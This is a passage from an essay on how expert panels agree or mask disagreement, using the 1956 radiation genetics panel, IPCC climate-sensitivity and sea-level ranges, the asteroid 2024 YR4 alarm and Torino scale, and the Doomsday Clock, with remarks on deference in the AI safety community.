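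Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, where some researchers emphasise near-term concerns and others long-term ones. They propose that the two groups keep their differences but cooperate on selected projects that serve both. In a summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they add that the real disagreements do not divide neatly into near-term and long-term camps. A duty to report serious AI incidents seems a good candidate for such a project. Someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about extinction could both use the records. They might still disagree about which incidents count as serious, and the agreement would then break down when somebody had to design the reporting form.

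### The radiation geneticists of 1956

In the mid-1950s leading geneticists publicly disagreed about the danger of fallout with officials of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear weapons programme. The National Academy of Sciences set up several committees to assess the evidence. Its genetics panel had sixteen members, including the chairman, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, who was not a geneticist. The panel published its report in June 1956.

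The members agreed that radiation causes mutations and that nearly all detectable mutations are harmful. They also agreed that the harm is proportional to the total dose a person's reproductive cells accumulate before that person has children, and that no dose is small enough to be harmless. They disagreed about how to measure the harm.

H. J. Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, wanted to count mutations. In his view every harmful mutation eventually dies out because someone who carries it dies early or has fewer children, so the number of mutations measures the total damage over all generations. Goldstein and Stawkowski (2026), in *Of Epistemes and Insects*, draw on the recollections of James Crow, another member, who said that this was the panel's main disagreement. Many members thought it misleading to equate human welfare with reproductive success.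 On Muller's count, a mutation that kills an embryo in its first days matters as much as one that leaves a child severely disabled. Muller saw the difficulty but knew of no other way to estimate effects that stretch into the far future. (Goldstein and Stawkowski also place Muller's rival Theodosius Dobzhansky on the panel, but the list of members printed with the 1956 report does not include him.)

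Other members preferred to start from visible disabilities. About 2% of American babies had a tangible defect of simple genetic origin, which meant two million in the next hundred million births. The panel defined the "doubling dose" as the amount of radiation that would cause as many mutations as occur naturally. If every generation received that dose, the two million cases would eventually become four million.

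Nobody had measured the doubling dose in people. Estimates from the panel's members and from specialists abroad ran from 5 roentgens (the unit of exposure then in use) to 150 or more, and several experienced geneticists favoured 30 to 80. The panel calculated that 10 extra roentgens in every generation would eventually add about 500,000 cases per generation, which implies a doubling dose of 40. The same calculation gives a thirtyfold range of results, from about 130,000 cases if the doubling dose is 150 to four million if it is 5.

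Six members also tried Muller's approach. Each estimated how many mutations the next generation would inherit if the whole US population received a single dose of 10 roentgens. According to the published report, four of the six best estimates were very close to five million and the other two were within a factor of two. But the six thought the true number could be ten times higher or lower, so the range ran from 500,000 to 50 million. Some of their colleagues thought the calculation meant very little.

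The panel nevertheless recommended a single limit of 10 roentgens of man-made radiation, averaged over the population, from conception to age 30. The members did not derive this number from any estimate of harm. They called it "reasonable (not harmless, mind you, but reasonable)", urged everyone to stay as far below it as possible, and left it to a more representative group to weigh genetic damage against defence and nuclear power. Medical X-rays already accounted for 3 or 4 of the 10 roentgens, and fallout, which had caused the alarm, for about a tenth of one roentgen.

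The members could agree because their advice did not depend on the number they disagreed about. Skipping a needless X-ray has almost no downside, so it is worth doing at either end of their thirtyfold range of estimates. Sunstein described something close to this, and the panel nearly said the same when it wrote that "traveling by different routes, different geneticists arrive at the same conclusion".

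### What the panel left out

Beatty (2006), in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, used the 1956 panel to ask why scientists would present a united position instead of reporting how far they disagreed. He considers several motives. Experts may think that hearing one voice is good for the public, as some parents think it is good for children. They may also fear that open quarrels would make people doubt their competence, especially if they have no past successes to point to. In a passage that Goldstein and Stawkowski quote, he says the panel's members were genuinely concerned that some less knowledgeable group would exploit their disagreements and impose much less justifiable standards.

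That motive is respectable, but hiding disagreement has a drawback. *Masking Expert Disagreement*, a blog post about Beatty's paper, asks whether the public may reasonably infer that experts who hide their differences know less than they pretend. Bayes' rule supports some suspicion. If a committee would announce unanimity whether or not its members agreed, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of agreement.

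The toxicologist Edward Calabrese gives a much harsher reading in *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling* (2015), using the panel's letters and transcripts. He says that the members' estimates diverged wildly, and that the members withheld them because publication would have undercut their case for a linear model, in which harm is proportional to dose with no safe threshold. He calls this falsification and fabrication of the research record. Critics of the panel also quote a letter from a year later, in which one geneticist told another that they were "willing to stretch a point when necessary" for the sake of genetics research. In 2015 several scientists asked the journal *Science* to retract the report.

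The published text does not support the charge very well. It discloses the tenfold uncertainty in each direction and the fact that some geneticists rejected the method. It leaves out who made which estimate and why only six members' estimates appear, so a charge of omission is easier to support than one of fabrication. The physicist Jan Beyea replied to Calabrese in 2016 that later Academy panels formed their own view of the linear model from data on mice and people, so its acceptance did not depend on the 1956 report.

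Several participants in this dispute have a stake in it. Calabrese declares that the US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation have funded his research on dose response, though not this paper. The American Nuclear Society's *Motives for pushing a no-threshold dose radiation risk model (LNT) in 1955-56* claims that most of the geneticists cared more about a political narrative than about the question they were supposed to answer. It bases this claim on what its writer calls a "translation" of a historian's academic prose. The society represents nuclear professionals, many of whom would benefit from looser limits. Pressure may also have come from the other direction, since Academy scientists had negotiated the study with the Atomic Energy Commission and Britain's Medical Research Council.

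The panel also asked for the 10-roentgen limit to be reconsidered periodically, to keep the dose "at the lowest practicable level". That provides for lowering the limit but not for raising it, even if low doses proved less harmful than the members believed. In 1987 Crow wrote that safety standards had become stricter than even Muller had dared to advocate. He thought Muller had been too effective and had left the public with an irrational fear of low-level radiation, though he blamed this fear more on assumptions about cancer than on genetics. Goldstein and Stawkowski doubt that Muller's view won so completely, and think regulators still assume too readily that populations recover from radiation.

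### Whether signers must believe what they sign

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued since the 1980s that a group, such as the panel, can hold a view that none of its members holds. On her account, a group believes something when its members jointly commit to accepting it as a body. In her example, a discussion group settles on an interpretation of a poem. Members may privately doubt it, but if one of them later flatly contradicts it without adding that this is only a personal opinion, the others are entitled to object.

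A group can endorse a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose three experts vote on a report sentence by sentence. The first thinks AI systems will be able to escape human control and will have a reason to. The second thinks they will be able to but will have no reason. The third thinks they will have a reason but won't be able to. The claim that AI systems will be able to escape passes by two votes to one, and so does the claim that they will have a reason to. The group therefore concludes that AI systems will have both the ability and a reason to escape, which only the first expert believes.

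Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright argued in 2021 that scientists may properly publish a conclusion that is false, that the evidence does not justify, and that they do not believe themselves. Science benefits when some people develop an unpopular theory and make the best case for it. If everyone waited for the total evidence to convince them, much of this work would never happen. Dang and Bright's historical example is the early twentieth-century work of the physicist William Henry Bragg.

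Their argument is about results that scientists present to other scientists, who know that a paper is one contribution to a long debate. A minister who reads a public warning, however, will probably count fifty signatures as fifty opinions, so the wording matters. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% can honestly sign a statement that the risk deserves action, but not one that calls catastrophe likely.

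In *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, Beatty and Moore (2010) propose a form of joint acceptance called "deliberative acceptance", in which the group adopts a position and also reports accurately who disagrees. In their view, the quality of the deliberation gives a conclusion its authority, and deliberation is better when it includes a minority that the others cannot dismiss. The 1956 panel could have done this by recommending 10 roentgens and printing every member's estimate of the harm alongside.

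### Whether early consensus harms inquiry

Beatty and Moore value dissent because it makes the group's conclusions more trustworthy. The philosopher Miriam Solomon goes further and denies that consensus should be a goal of science. In *Social Empiricism* (2001) she argued that a scientific community should unite behind a theory only when that theory has all the empirical successes, and that until then researchers should divide their efforts among the rival theories. She later argued that discussion can make a group's judgement worse, because members under pressure to agree may keep quiet about evidence that only they have.

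Kevin Zollman, also a philosopher, used computer models to show how this could happen. In papers from 2007 and 2010, he simulated scientists who choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each scientist uses whichever method currently seems better, sees the results of colleagues in their network, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

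An example with medical treatments shows how they can go wrong. Suppose the old treatment works for 50% of patients, and doctors know the new one works for either 55% or 45% but not that the true figure is 55%. A doctor who is 60% confident that the new treatment is better reads that it helped only three of the first ten patients. A result at least that bad happens about one time in ten even when the new treatment is better. The likelihood ratio is 0.45, so the doctor's confidence falls to 40% and they go back to the old treatment. If every doctor starts from the same opinion and sees the same report, they all go back, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If only a few doctors see the report, the others keep using the new treatment, and their better results eventually spread.

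In Zollman's simulations, scientists who heard from only two neighbours settled on the better method more often than scientists who heard from everyone, although they took longer. Strong initial opinions also helped, because stubborn scientists kept testing the method that others had given up. Sparse communication and strong opinions together were harmful, because the disagreement then lasted too long. Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea until the 1980s, when it turned out to be right.

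In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested the model's robustness and found that restricting communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few scientists, small studies and methods that are almost equally good. Otherwise it mainly slows people down. Zollman's result is therefore not a general reason for experts to stop talking to each other. The model also poorly describes how people arrive at a p(doom), because its simulated scientists get a steady supply of outcomes. It better fits the choice between lines of safety research. If everyone abandoned a promising method after one disappointing paper, they would repeat the ulcer researchers' mistake.

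### Deference, venues and money in AI safety

Sociologists have begun to ask whether AI safety researchers form such a closely connected group. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace how several communities came together around effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), existential risk and AI safety. They say that the resulting community develops and spreads its ideas through web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Views could converge in this way without anyone applying pressure. A student might meet the arguments on a forum, take career advice from the same circle, and then write papers for colleagues who came in by the same route.

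The description of the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* puts Ahmed's view more strongly. It calls AI safety a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and traces much of it to American hostility to China. The 2024 paper only weakly supports this stronger claim. It describes one community qualitatively and does not examine parallel ones in depth, such as the researchers who document present-day harms of AI, who presumably have their own forums and funders. Shared venues can explain how a belief spread, but they may spread true beliefs as well as false ones.

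Shared venues make agreement less informative. Suppose a hundred experts each give an estimate, and the correlation between any two of their errors is 0.5 because they read the same essays and trust the same people. The average of their estimates is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. With n experts and correlation r, the equivalent number of independent experts is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which here is 100 / 50.5, or about 2. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%, given in deference to others, is a small example of this dependence.

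People in the field have made similar criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews from 2023 and early 2024, asked participants what mistakes the community had made, and the answers included insularity and too little independent thought. It also asked them to avoid deferring to others and to answer as far as possible from their own model of the world, which the interviewer called their "inside view". This is a sensible remedy for double counting, although someone who has spent years in a community may no longer know which of their opinions came from it.

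Another reply is that separation from universities had advantages. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and in doing so shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. A young researcher with an odd question did not have to wait for an established department to take it seriously. But those departments also include people unsympathetic to the question, whose objections are useful. Defenders can add that Hinton spent his career in mainstream neural network research, so the community's forums and career advisers cannot explain everyone's concern.

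Funders have sometimes paid for disagreement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety research, held an essay contest on AI risk. One first prize went to an argument that financial markets are not pricing in the near-term arrival of transformative AI, and another to a critique of a well-known argument for expecting sudden, catastrophic failures of alignment. Such prizes give people a reason to publish unwelcome arguments, although the funder still chooses the questions and the judges.

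## Historical records: climate science and asteroid tracking

The geneticists of 1956 show how experts can settle on a number at one moment. We can see what happens to such numbers afterwards in climate science and asteroid tracking, where experts have published the same estimate many times. Climate scientists have been revising one for more than forty years, while astronomers sometimes revise theirs overnight.

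### A range that stayed put

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's average surface temperature would eventually rise if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. In 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C as the most probable value. They started from the results of two groups of modellers, about 2°C and about 4°C, and widened the range by half a degree at each end. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research every five to eight years, has published estimates of climate sensitivity since 1990.

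| Year | Source | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney's committee | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C |
| 1990 | IPCC, first report | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 1995 | IPCC, second report | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 2001 | IPCC, third report | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| 2007 | IPCC, fourth report | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| 2013 | IPCC, fifth report | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| 2021 | IPCC, sixth report | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

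In the IPCC's 2013 report, climate scientists agreed on a range for climate sensitivity but gave no best estimate, because different lines of evidence pointed to different values.

Van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven, Shackley and Brian Wynne studied the first two decades of this record in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998). The science changed a great deal in that time, but the range did not. In 1990, for example, the models gave values from 1.9 to 5.2°C, and the panel's authors decided that this was no reason to alter the accepted figures. The meaning of the range also shifted. Sometimes it stood for the spread of model results, and sometimes for the experts' own judgement of where the true value lay. Van der Sluijs and his co-authors called the range an anchoring device because it connected the work of people who needed it for different purposes. They thought its imprecision helped,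 since a modeller, an economist and a diplomat could each interpret it in their own way. Lahn describes climate sensitivity as a boundary object, like the specimens in the Berkeley museum.

The same record has a less sociological explanation, which is that the evidence never justified a change. Doubled carbon dioxide would by itself warm the surface by about 1.2°C. That warming changes water vapour, ice and clouds, and these changes cause more warming. If the feedbacks return a fraction f of any warming as further warming, the total is

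1.2 / (1 − f).

The total is 1.5°C when f is 0.2, 3°C when f is 0.6, and about 4.5°C when f is 0.73. Scientists study f piece by piece. An error in f changes the total much more when f is high: going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.6°C, but going from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 2°C. Researchers could therefore learn a lot about clouds and still be unable to lower the top of the range.

The IPCC did change the range, raising its lower end in 2007 and lowering it again in 2013, after studies of the warming already on record had pointed to low values. This is consistent with responding to evidence. But we can't tell from unchanged numbers alone whether the authors were anchored to the earlier range or new evidence kept cancelling out. The changing reasons given for the range are better evidence of anchoring, at least for the period before 2000.

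The estimated range for climate sensitivity finally narrowed after Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence in 2020: the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past, including the last ice age. Using Bayes' rule, they found a 66% chance that climate sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C. The IPCC weighed the same kinds of evidence and settled on 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. Results from the newest models varied more than ever, from 1.8 to 5.6°C, so the IPCC would have had to widen its range if it had still based it on the models.

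The new range lies entirely inside Charney's, and his 3°C is still the best estimate. His committee did well, though models from just two groups could not have justified much confidence in 1979. The value is still disputed. James Hansen's model had supplied Charney's higher figure, and in 2023 he and his colleagues argued for about 4.8°C.

### What the panel means by "likely"

The ranges in the later reports come with a stated probability. Since 2001 the IPCC has assigned probabilities to its words for likelihood. In the current version, "virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The 2021 report gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for climate sensitivity and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

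The authors rate their confidence in a finding on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. This lets them report, for example, a worrying result even when they have little confidence in it.

Terms such as "likely" are precise enough to check but loose enough for people with different estimates to accept. In 2007 the likely range for climate sensitivity was 2 to 4.5°C. Suppose one author saw a 2% chance that it exceeds 6°C and another saw a 15% chance. Both could accept the range, because "likely" leaves up to a third of the probability outside it. The agreed range therefore hides a disagreement that might not matter much to someone planning ordinary flood defences but is the main question for someone worried about catastrophe.

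Readers do not always interpret probability terms as the authors intend. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed volunteers sentences from the 2007 report, and the volunteers typically took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%.

### The missing ice

The 2007 report also projected that the sea would rise 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century. This range left out the possibility that the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would start sliding into the sea much faster. If the West Antarctic ice sheet broke up, it could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia.

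Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), reconstruct the IPCC's decision from interviews and published work. In the years before the report, parts of West Antarctica had changed much faster than the ice-sheet models predicted. Some experts thought this was a passing fluctuation, while others changed their minds about the future of the ice. The IPCC added up what it could calculate reasonably well: the expansion of warming sea water, melting mountain glaciers and melting at the surface of the ice sheets. It then made a small adjustment that assumed the ice would keep flowing at about its recent rate, and reported "no consensus" on the long-term future of Antarctica. It could instead have used the models with a warning, published several rough estimates and discussed how far to trust each, or called its own figure a probable lower bound.

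The disagreement about the ice kept it out of the calculation, which made the published range narrower and lower. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. The 2001 report had given an upper figure of 0.88 metres, so anyone who compared this with the later figure of 0.59 might have thought the danger had shrunk.

In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) objected that agreed numbers of this kind become anchored in policymakers' minds. They argued that governments had needed a consensus to accept that climate change was real, but now needed to know about the extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out. Van der Sluijs (2010) argued more broadly that seeking consensus gives too little exposure to dissent, and that this had politicised climate science and held back political debate in the Netherlands.

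The panel's defenders replied quickly in a letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). It accused Oppenheimer and his co-authors of "several misleading statements" and disputed the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk. Several scientists who wrote the report told Brysse's team that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had. The rough estimates had not yet passed peer review, and the models were visibly failing. The panel also warned in its summary that larger values could not be excluded, and it gave no upper bound.

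The panel probably had no honest number to give for the ice, but it could have been more careful about the number it did give. When a newspaper prints a range without its caveat, readers can't tell that an important part is missing. By 2021 the panel had found a better way to present the problem. It gave a likely range for each emissions scenario and added that, with very high emissions, it could not rule out a rise of nearly two metres by 2100. Oppenheimer's group had asked for something like this fourteen years earlier.

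### Whether scientists lean towards less drama

Brysse and her colleagues see the missing ice as an example of a general habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists value restraint so highly that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Statistical practice encourages this, because researchers usually take more care to avoid reporting an effect that isn't there than to avoid missing a real one. Brysse's team found similar behaviour in the dispute over whether a giant meteorite killed the dinosaurs. Some geologists disliked that idea because it was so spectacular, even though no industry was lobbying them.

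Their main evidence is a comparison of old projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic sea ice shrank faster than the models projected, and the projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost might release.

But the evidence is uneven. The panel's 1990 report projected more warming than occurred, and its next three reports were about right on temperature. Its 2007 report made slightly stronger claims about hurricanes than a later group of ten experts with a wide range of opinions did. Brysse and colleagues also treat as independent two of their main sources, a 2007 paper and a 2009 review called *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, although the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf worked on both. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17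 model projections of global temperature published since 1970. Once they allowed for actual emissions, 14 were consistent with the observed warming. If scientists had a general habit of playing down drama, it should have shown up in these projections too.

The thesis fits sea level and ice better than it fits temperature. It may apply mainly where scientists have no trusted model and must choose between making an alarming guess and saying nothing. Oppenheimer is an author of both this paper and the 2007 critique, so the two should not count as independent assessments of the panel.

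### Burning embers

Since 2001 the IPCC has also summarised the dangers of warming in a diagram nicknamed "burning embers". It has five bars, one for each of the panel's reasons for concern, such as extreme weather, damage to threatened ecosystems, and large sudden changes like the loss of an ice sheet. Each bar turns from white through yellow to red as the temperature rises. In 2014 the IPCC added purple for very high risk. IPCC authors decide where the colours change by reading the research and using their judgement, since there is no formula for converting the evidence into a level of risk.

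The colours on the diagram have moved towards lower temperatures. The 2014 report put the high risk of large sudden changes at around 4°C of warming, and a special report in 2018 moved it to 2.5°C because of new observations and models of West Antarctica. The 2014 report showed very high risk in two of the five bars, while the 2022 report showed it in all five, beginning somewhere between 1.2 and 4.5°C. The 2007 report had no updated diagram, and Joel Smith and colleagues published one separately in 2009.

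New evidence explains at least part of this movement. But if readers can predict that the next edition will be redder, the current edition breaks the rule on foreseeable revisions. The diagram may also change for reasons unrelated to climate evidence, because "high risk" depends on what people will tolerate, and a new team of authors may tolerate less than the last. Someone who sees only the diagram cannot tell a change in the world from a change in the standard for "high risk".

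### The asteroid alarm of 1998

In March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 would pass close to the Earth in October 2028. His best estimate was that it would miss by 46,000 km, about an eighth of the distance to the Moon. He told the press that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". Another astronomer calculated from Marsden's figures that the chance of a collision was at least one in a thousand, and news media around the world reported the story.

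Chapman (1999), in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, describes how Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory refuted the prediction. Within hours they had obtained the data and calculated an impact probability too small for their computer to represent. Astronomers cannot say exactly where an asteroid will be in thirty years, but they can map the region of positions that fit the observations. Marsden's figures suggested a broad region around his best estimate, with the Earth inside it. The actual region was more than a thousand times longer than it was wide and did not include the Earth, so the asteroid could come quite close but could not hit.

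The next day another astronomer found the asteroid on photographs from 1990, which put the miss at almost a million kilometres. Many reporters credited the photographs with ruling out an impact, but Chapman objects that the calculation had already done so. Anyone with the right software, he says, could have done that calculation more than two months earlier from data on Marsden's website, but it was nobody's job.

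On the first evening, two colleagues asked Marsden to circulate the new result, and he refused. He spent that summer trying to show that the asteroid could have struck the Earth after all. He found a chance of about one in a hundred thousand that in 2028 it would have passed through a "keyhole", a small region from which it would return to hit the Earth in a later year. Chodas agreed with that figure, but it did not justify the warning about 2028, and the 1990 photographs also ruled out a pass through the keyholes.

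### A scale with a formula

Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already proposed a scale for communicating such risks. A group of astronomers turned it down in 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Odds of Getting Hit by an Asteroid*, but they were more interested after the 1998 alarm. A workshop in Turin endorsed a revised version in June 1999, and the International Astronomical Union followed in July.

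At the workshop, the Italian astronomer Andrea Milani put up a slide and covered it. He said it described an asteroid that had some chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. He asked his colleagues to agree on rules for announcing such findings, and promised to follow them whatever they were. On the last day, once they had draft rules, he uncovered the slide. The asteroid was a couple of hundred metres across and had less than a one in a million chance of hitting the Earth, so under the new rules it did not need a special review. Because Milani had his colleagues draft the rules before they saw the details, nobody could adjust the rules to suit the case.

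The Torino scale rates asteroids from 0 to 10 by the probability of a collision and the energy it would release, which depends on the asteroid's mass and the square of its speed. Astronomers plot the two values on a chart divided into zones, which correspond to the levels. NASA describes level 0 as an effectively zero chance of collision or an object too small to matter, and level 1 as a routine discovery with no cause for public concern. Levels 3 and 4 require a probability of at least 1%, with level 3 for an asteroid that could destroy a locality and level 4 for one that could devastate a region. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain.

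The formula cannot correct a bad input. Binzel rated 1997 XF11 at 3.5 on his original five-point scale because he accepted the false one-in-a-thousand figure. The formula also leaves out how soon the collision would happen, so in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000) the level always appears with a date. The paper acknowledges that no single number can perfectly represent a risk with several dimensions.

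In 2005 the astronomers revised the scale's wording. The old text had described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern", which alarmed people more than the astronomers intended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming*. The new text described the same levels as meriting attention by astronomers. The calculations didn't change, so ratings from before and after the revision could still be compared, unlike those in the burning embers.

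### How 3% became zero

A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres across, large enough to wreck a city, and it had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. A month later the probability passed 1%, the threshold at which a rule more than a decade old required the International Asteroid Warning Network to notify the UN's space office. The network did so two days later, for the first time, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The asteroid also reached level 3 on the Torino scale.

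NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimate then rose to 2.3% and, on 18 February, to 3.1%, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations cut it to 1.5% overnight and to 0.28% the following night. A few days later it was 0.004%.

The estimated probability of impact rose because astronomers were steadily learning more about the orbit, though the rise looked like gradually worsening news. As the region of the asteroid's possible positions shrank, the Earth filled a growing share of that region for as long as it remained inside.

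Some round numbers show how this works. Imagine that the possible positions lie along a thin line through the Earth, and that the best estimate is always a miss by 100,000 km, measured from the Earth's centre. The error in this estimate follows a bell curve with a standard error of s kilometres, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the asteroid's true position is within s of the best estimate. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide. The chance of a hit is then approximately

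12,700 / (s√(2π)) × e^(−½(100,000/s)²).

As s shrinks, the first part of the formula grows because the Earth covers a larger share of the line. The second part shrinks because a miss of 100,000 km equals more standard errors. The table shows the result as observations accumulate.

| Standard error (s) | Best estimate of the miss, in standard errors | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.1 | 0.5% |
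| 500,000 km | 0.2 | 1.0% |
| 250,000 km | 0.4 | 1.9% |
| 100,000 km | 1 | 3.1% |
| 50,000 km | 2 | 1.4% |
| 25,000 km | 4 | 0.007% |

The best estimate is the same in every row. At first the error is so large that a predicted miss of 100,000 km is hardly different from a predicted direct hit. Once the error is much smaller than 100,000 km, the Earth is far out in the tail of the curve and the probability of impact drops sharply. The real best estimate for 2024 YR4 also shifted, but its probability changed in much the same way.

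This doesn't make the 3.1% estimate a mistake, because about three in every hundred asteroids that reach 3.1% should hit. David Rankin, an asteroid hunter with the Catalina Sky Survey, expected from the start that the odds would rise and then drop, according to Space.com's *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*. His expectation is compatible with the rule on foreseeable revisions, since a probable small rise can balance a less probable fall to zero.

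The Torino level fell according to a set rule, under which an asteroid less than 100 metres wide drops to 0 when its probability of impact goes below one in a thousand. Nobody had to decide whether the public was ready for an all-clear, or admit that the previous week's figure had been too high.

The same thing then happened with the Moon. In February 2025 the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon rose from 0.8% to 1.7%, and by June it was 4.3%. Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again, but in February 2026 two of them found it with the James Webb Space Telescope. It will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon (Strickland, 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). The new observations rule out any collision with the Earth or the Moon for at least a hundred years (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially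 hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*).

### A clock without a rule

The best-known indicator of catastrophic risk, the Doomsday Clock, works differently. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, put a clock on its cover with the hands at seven minutes to midnight, which stands for global catastrophe. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose seven minutes because it looked good. The magazine's editor decided when to move the hands until his death in 1973, and a board of experts has decided since then. The hands were farthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, when the Cold War was ending.

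The board discusses the year's events and agrees on a time without using a formula, and the minutes do not stand for a probability or a date. In January 2025 it moved the clock from 90 seconds to midnight to 89, a change nobody outside the board could have calculated. The clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was over before the editor could have reacted. It next moved in 1963, away from midnight, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. The board has since begun to consider climate change, biological threats and AI as well, so the 1953 and 2025 settings do not measure the same thing.

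The Doomsday Clock can reflect things that no one knows how to put into a formula, such as the temper of a head of state. It also expresses shared concern well, since board members with very different estimates of the risk can agree to move the hands forward. But it gives them little reason to change those estimates, because no observation could show that a setting of 89 seconds to midnight was wrong.

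### What a revision costs

Astronomers gave the all-clear on 2024 YR4 two months after its discovery, while climate scientists took 42 years to narrow Charney's range. The most obvious difference is the speed of feedback. On a clear night, astronomers can measure an asteroid's new positions and test its predicted orbit against them. Nobody has observed climate sensitivity directly, because carbon dioxide has not yet doubled and the oceans would take centuries to finish warming if it did. Researchers have to infer it from evidence that arrives slowly and has several possible interpretations.

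But fast feedback was not enough in 1998. Marsden had the correct answer within hours and resisted it for months. He had made the prediction personally, using data that others could not yet see, so withdrawing it meant admitting an error to rivals he had already quarrelled with over a comet. By 2025, several centres were calculating the probability from shared observations, with a published scale and a fixed threshold for warning the UN, so nobody had to admit a personal error when the probability fell. Sherwood's team gave climate scientists something similar in 2020. Anyone who disagrees with the team's range can now say which piece of evidence they would weigh differently.

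A fixed rule needs a theory that people trust. Astronomers could write such a rule because they agree about gravity. In 2007 the IPCC had no equally trusted theory of how ice slides, so a formula would only have given false precision to whichever model it picked.

A revised estimate also meets more opposition when it would cost people money. When the asteroid's estimated chance of impact fell from 3.1% to almost zero, hardly anyone lost money, because no government had yet built a spacecraft to deflect it or moved a city out of its path. A higher estimate of climate sensitivity or sea-level rise implies stricter limits on fossil fuels and more expensive coastal defences, so the scientists who publish it can expect opposition. The climate scientist Ben Santer led the chapter of the 1995 report that attributed warming to human activity, and industry attacked him fiercely. A contributor to two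 of the panel's reports told Brysse's team that this had made later authors more cautious. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, believed that scientists' own best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the published ones.

Warning of a catastrophe can also hurt a scientist's standing with colleagues and funders. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen (2007) recalled that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative at the time, and that those who preached caution were better at getting research money. This is one person's recollection, and Hansen sided with the scientists he says were at a disadvantage.

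In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, after finding very high levels of the chlorine compound that destroys ozone. The late winter was warmer than expected, the clouds on which the reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the scientists of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Studies of whether false alarms reduce public trust in forecasters have found mixed results. In the winter of 2010–11, the Arctic stayed cold for longer than usual, and ozone there fell to the lowest level on record.

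## Forecasting experiments that brought opponents together

New observations settled the case of asteroid 2024 YR4 within two months of its discovery. Forecasts about the year 2100 can't be checked that quickly, but researchers can bring together people who disagree about them, have them argue, and record their estimates before and after. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock works, has done this in two projects on AI risk. A third project looked for better questions to argue about.

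### The tournament of 2022

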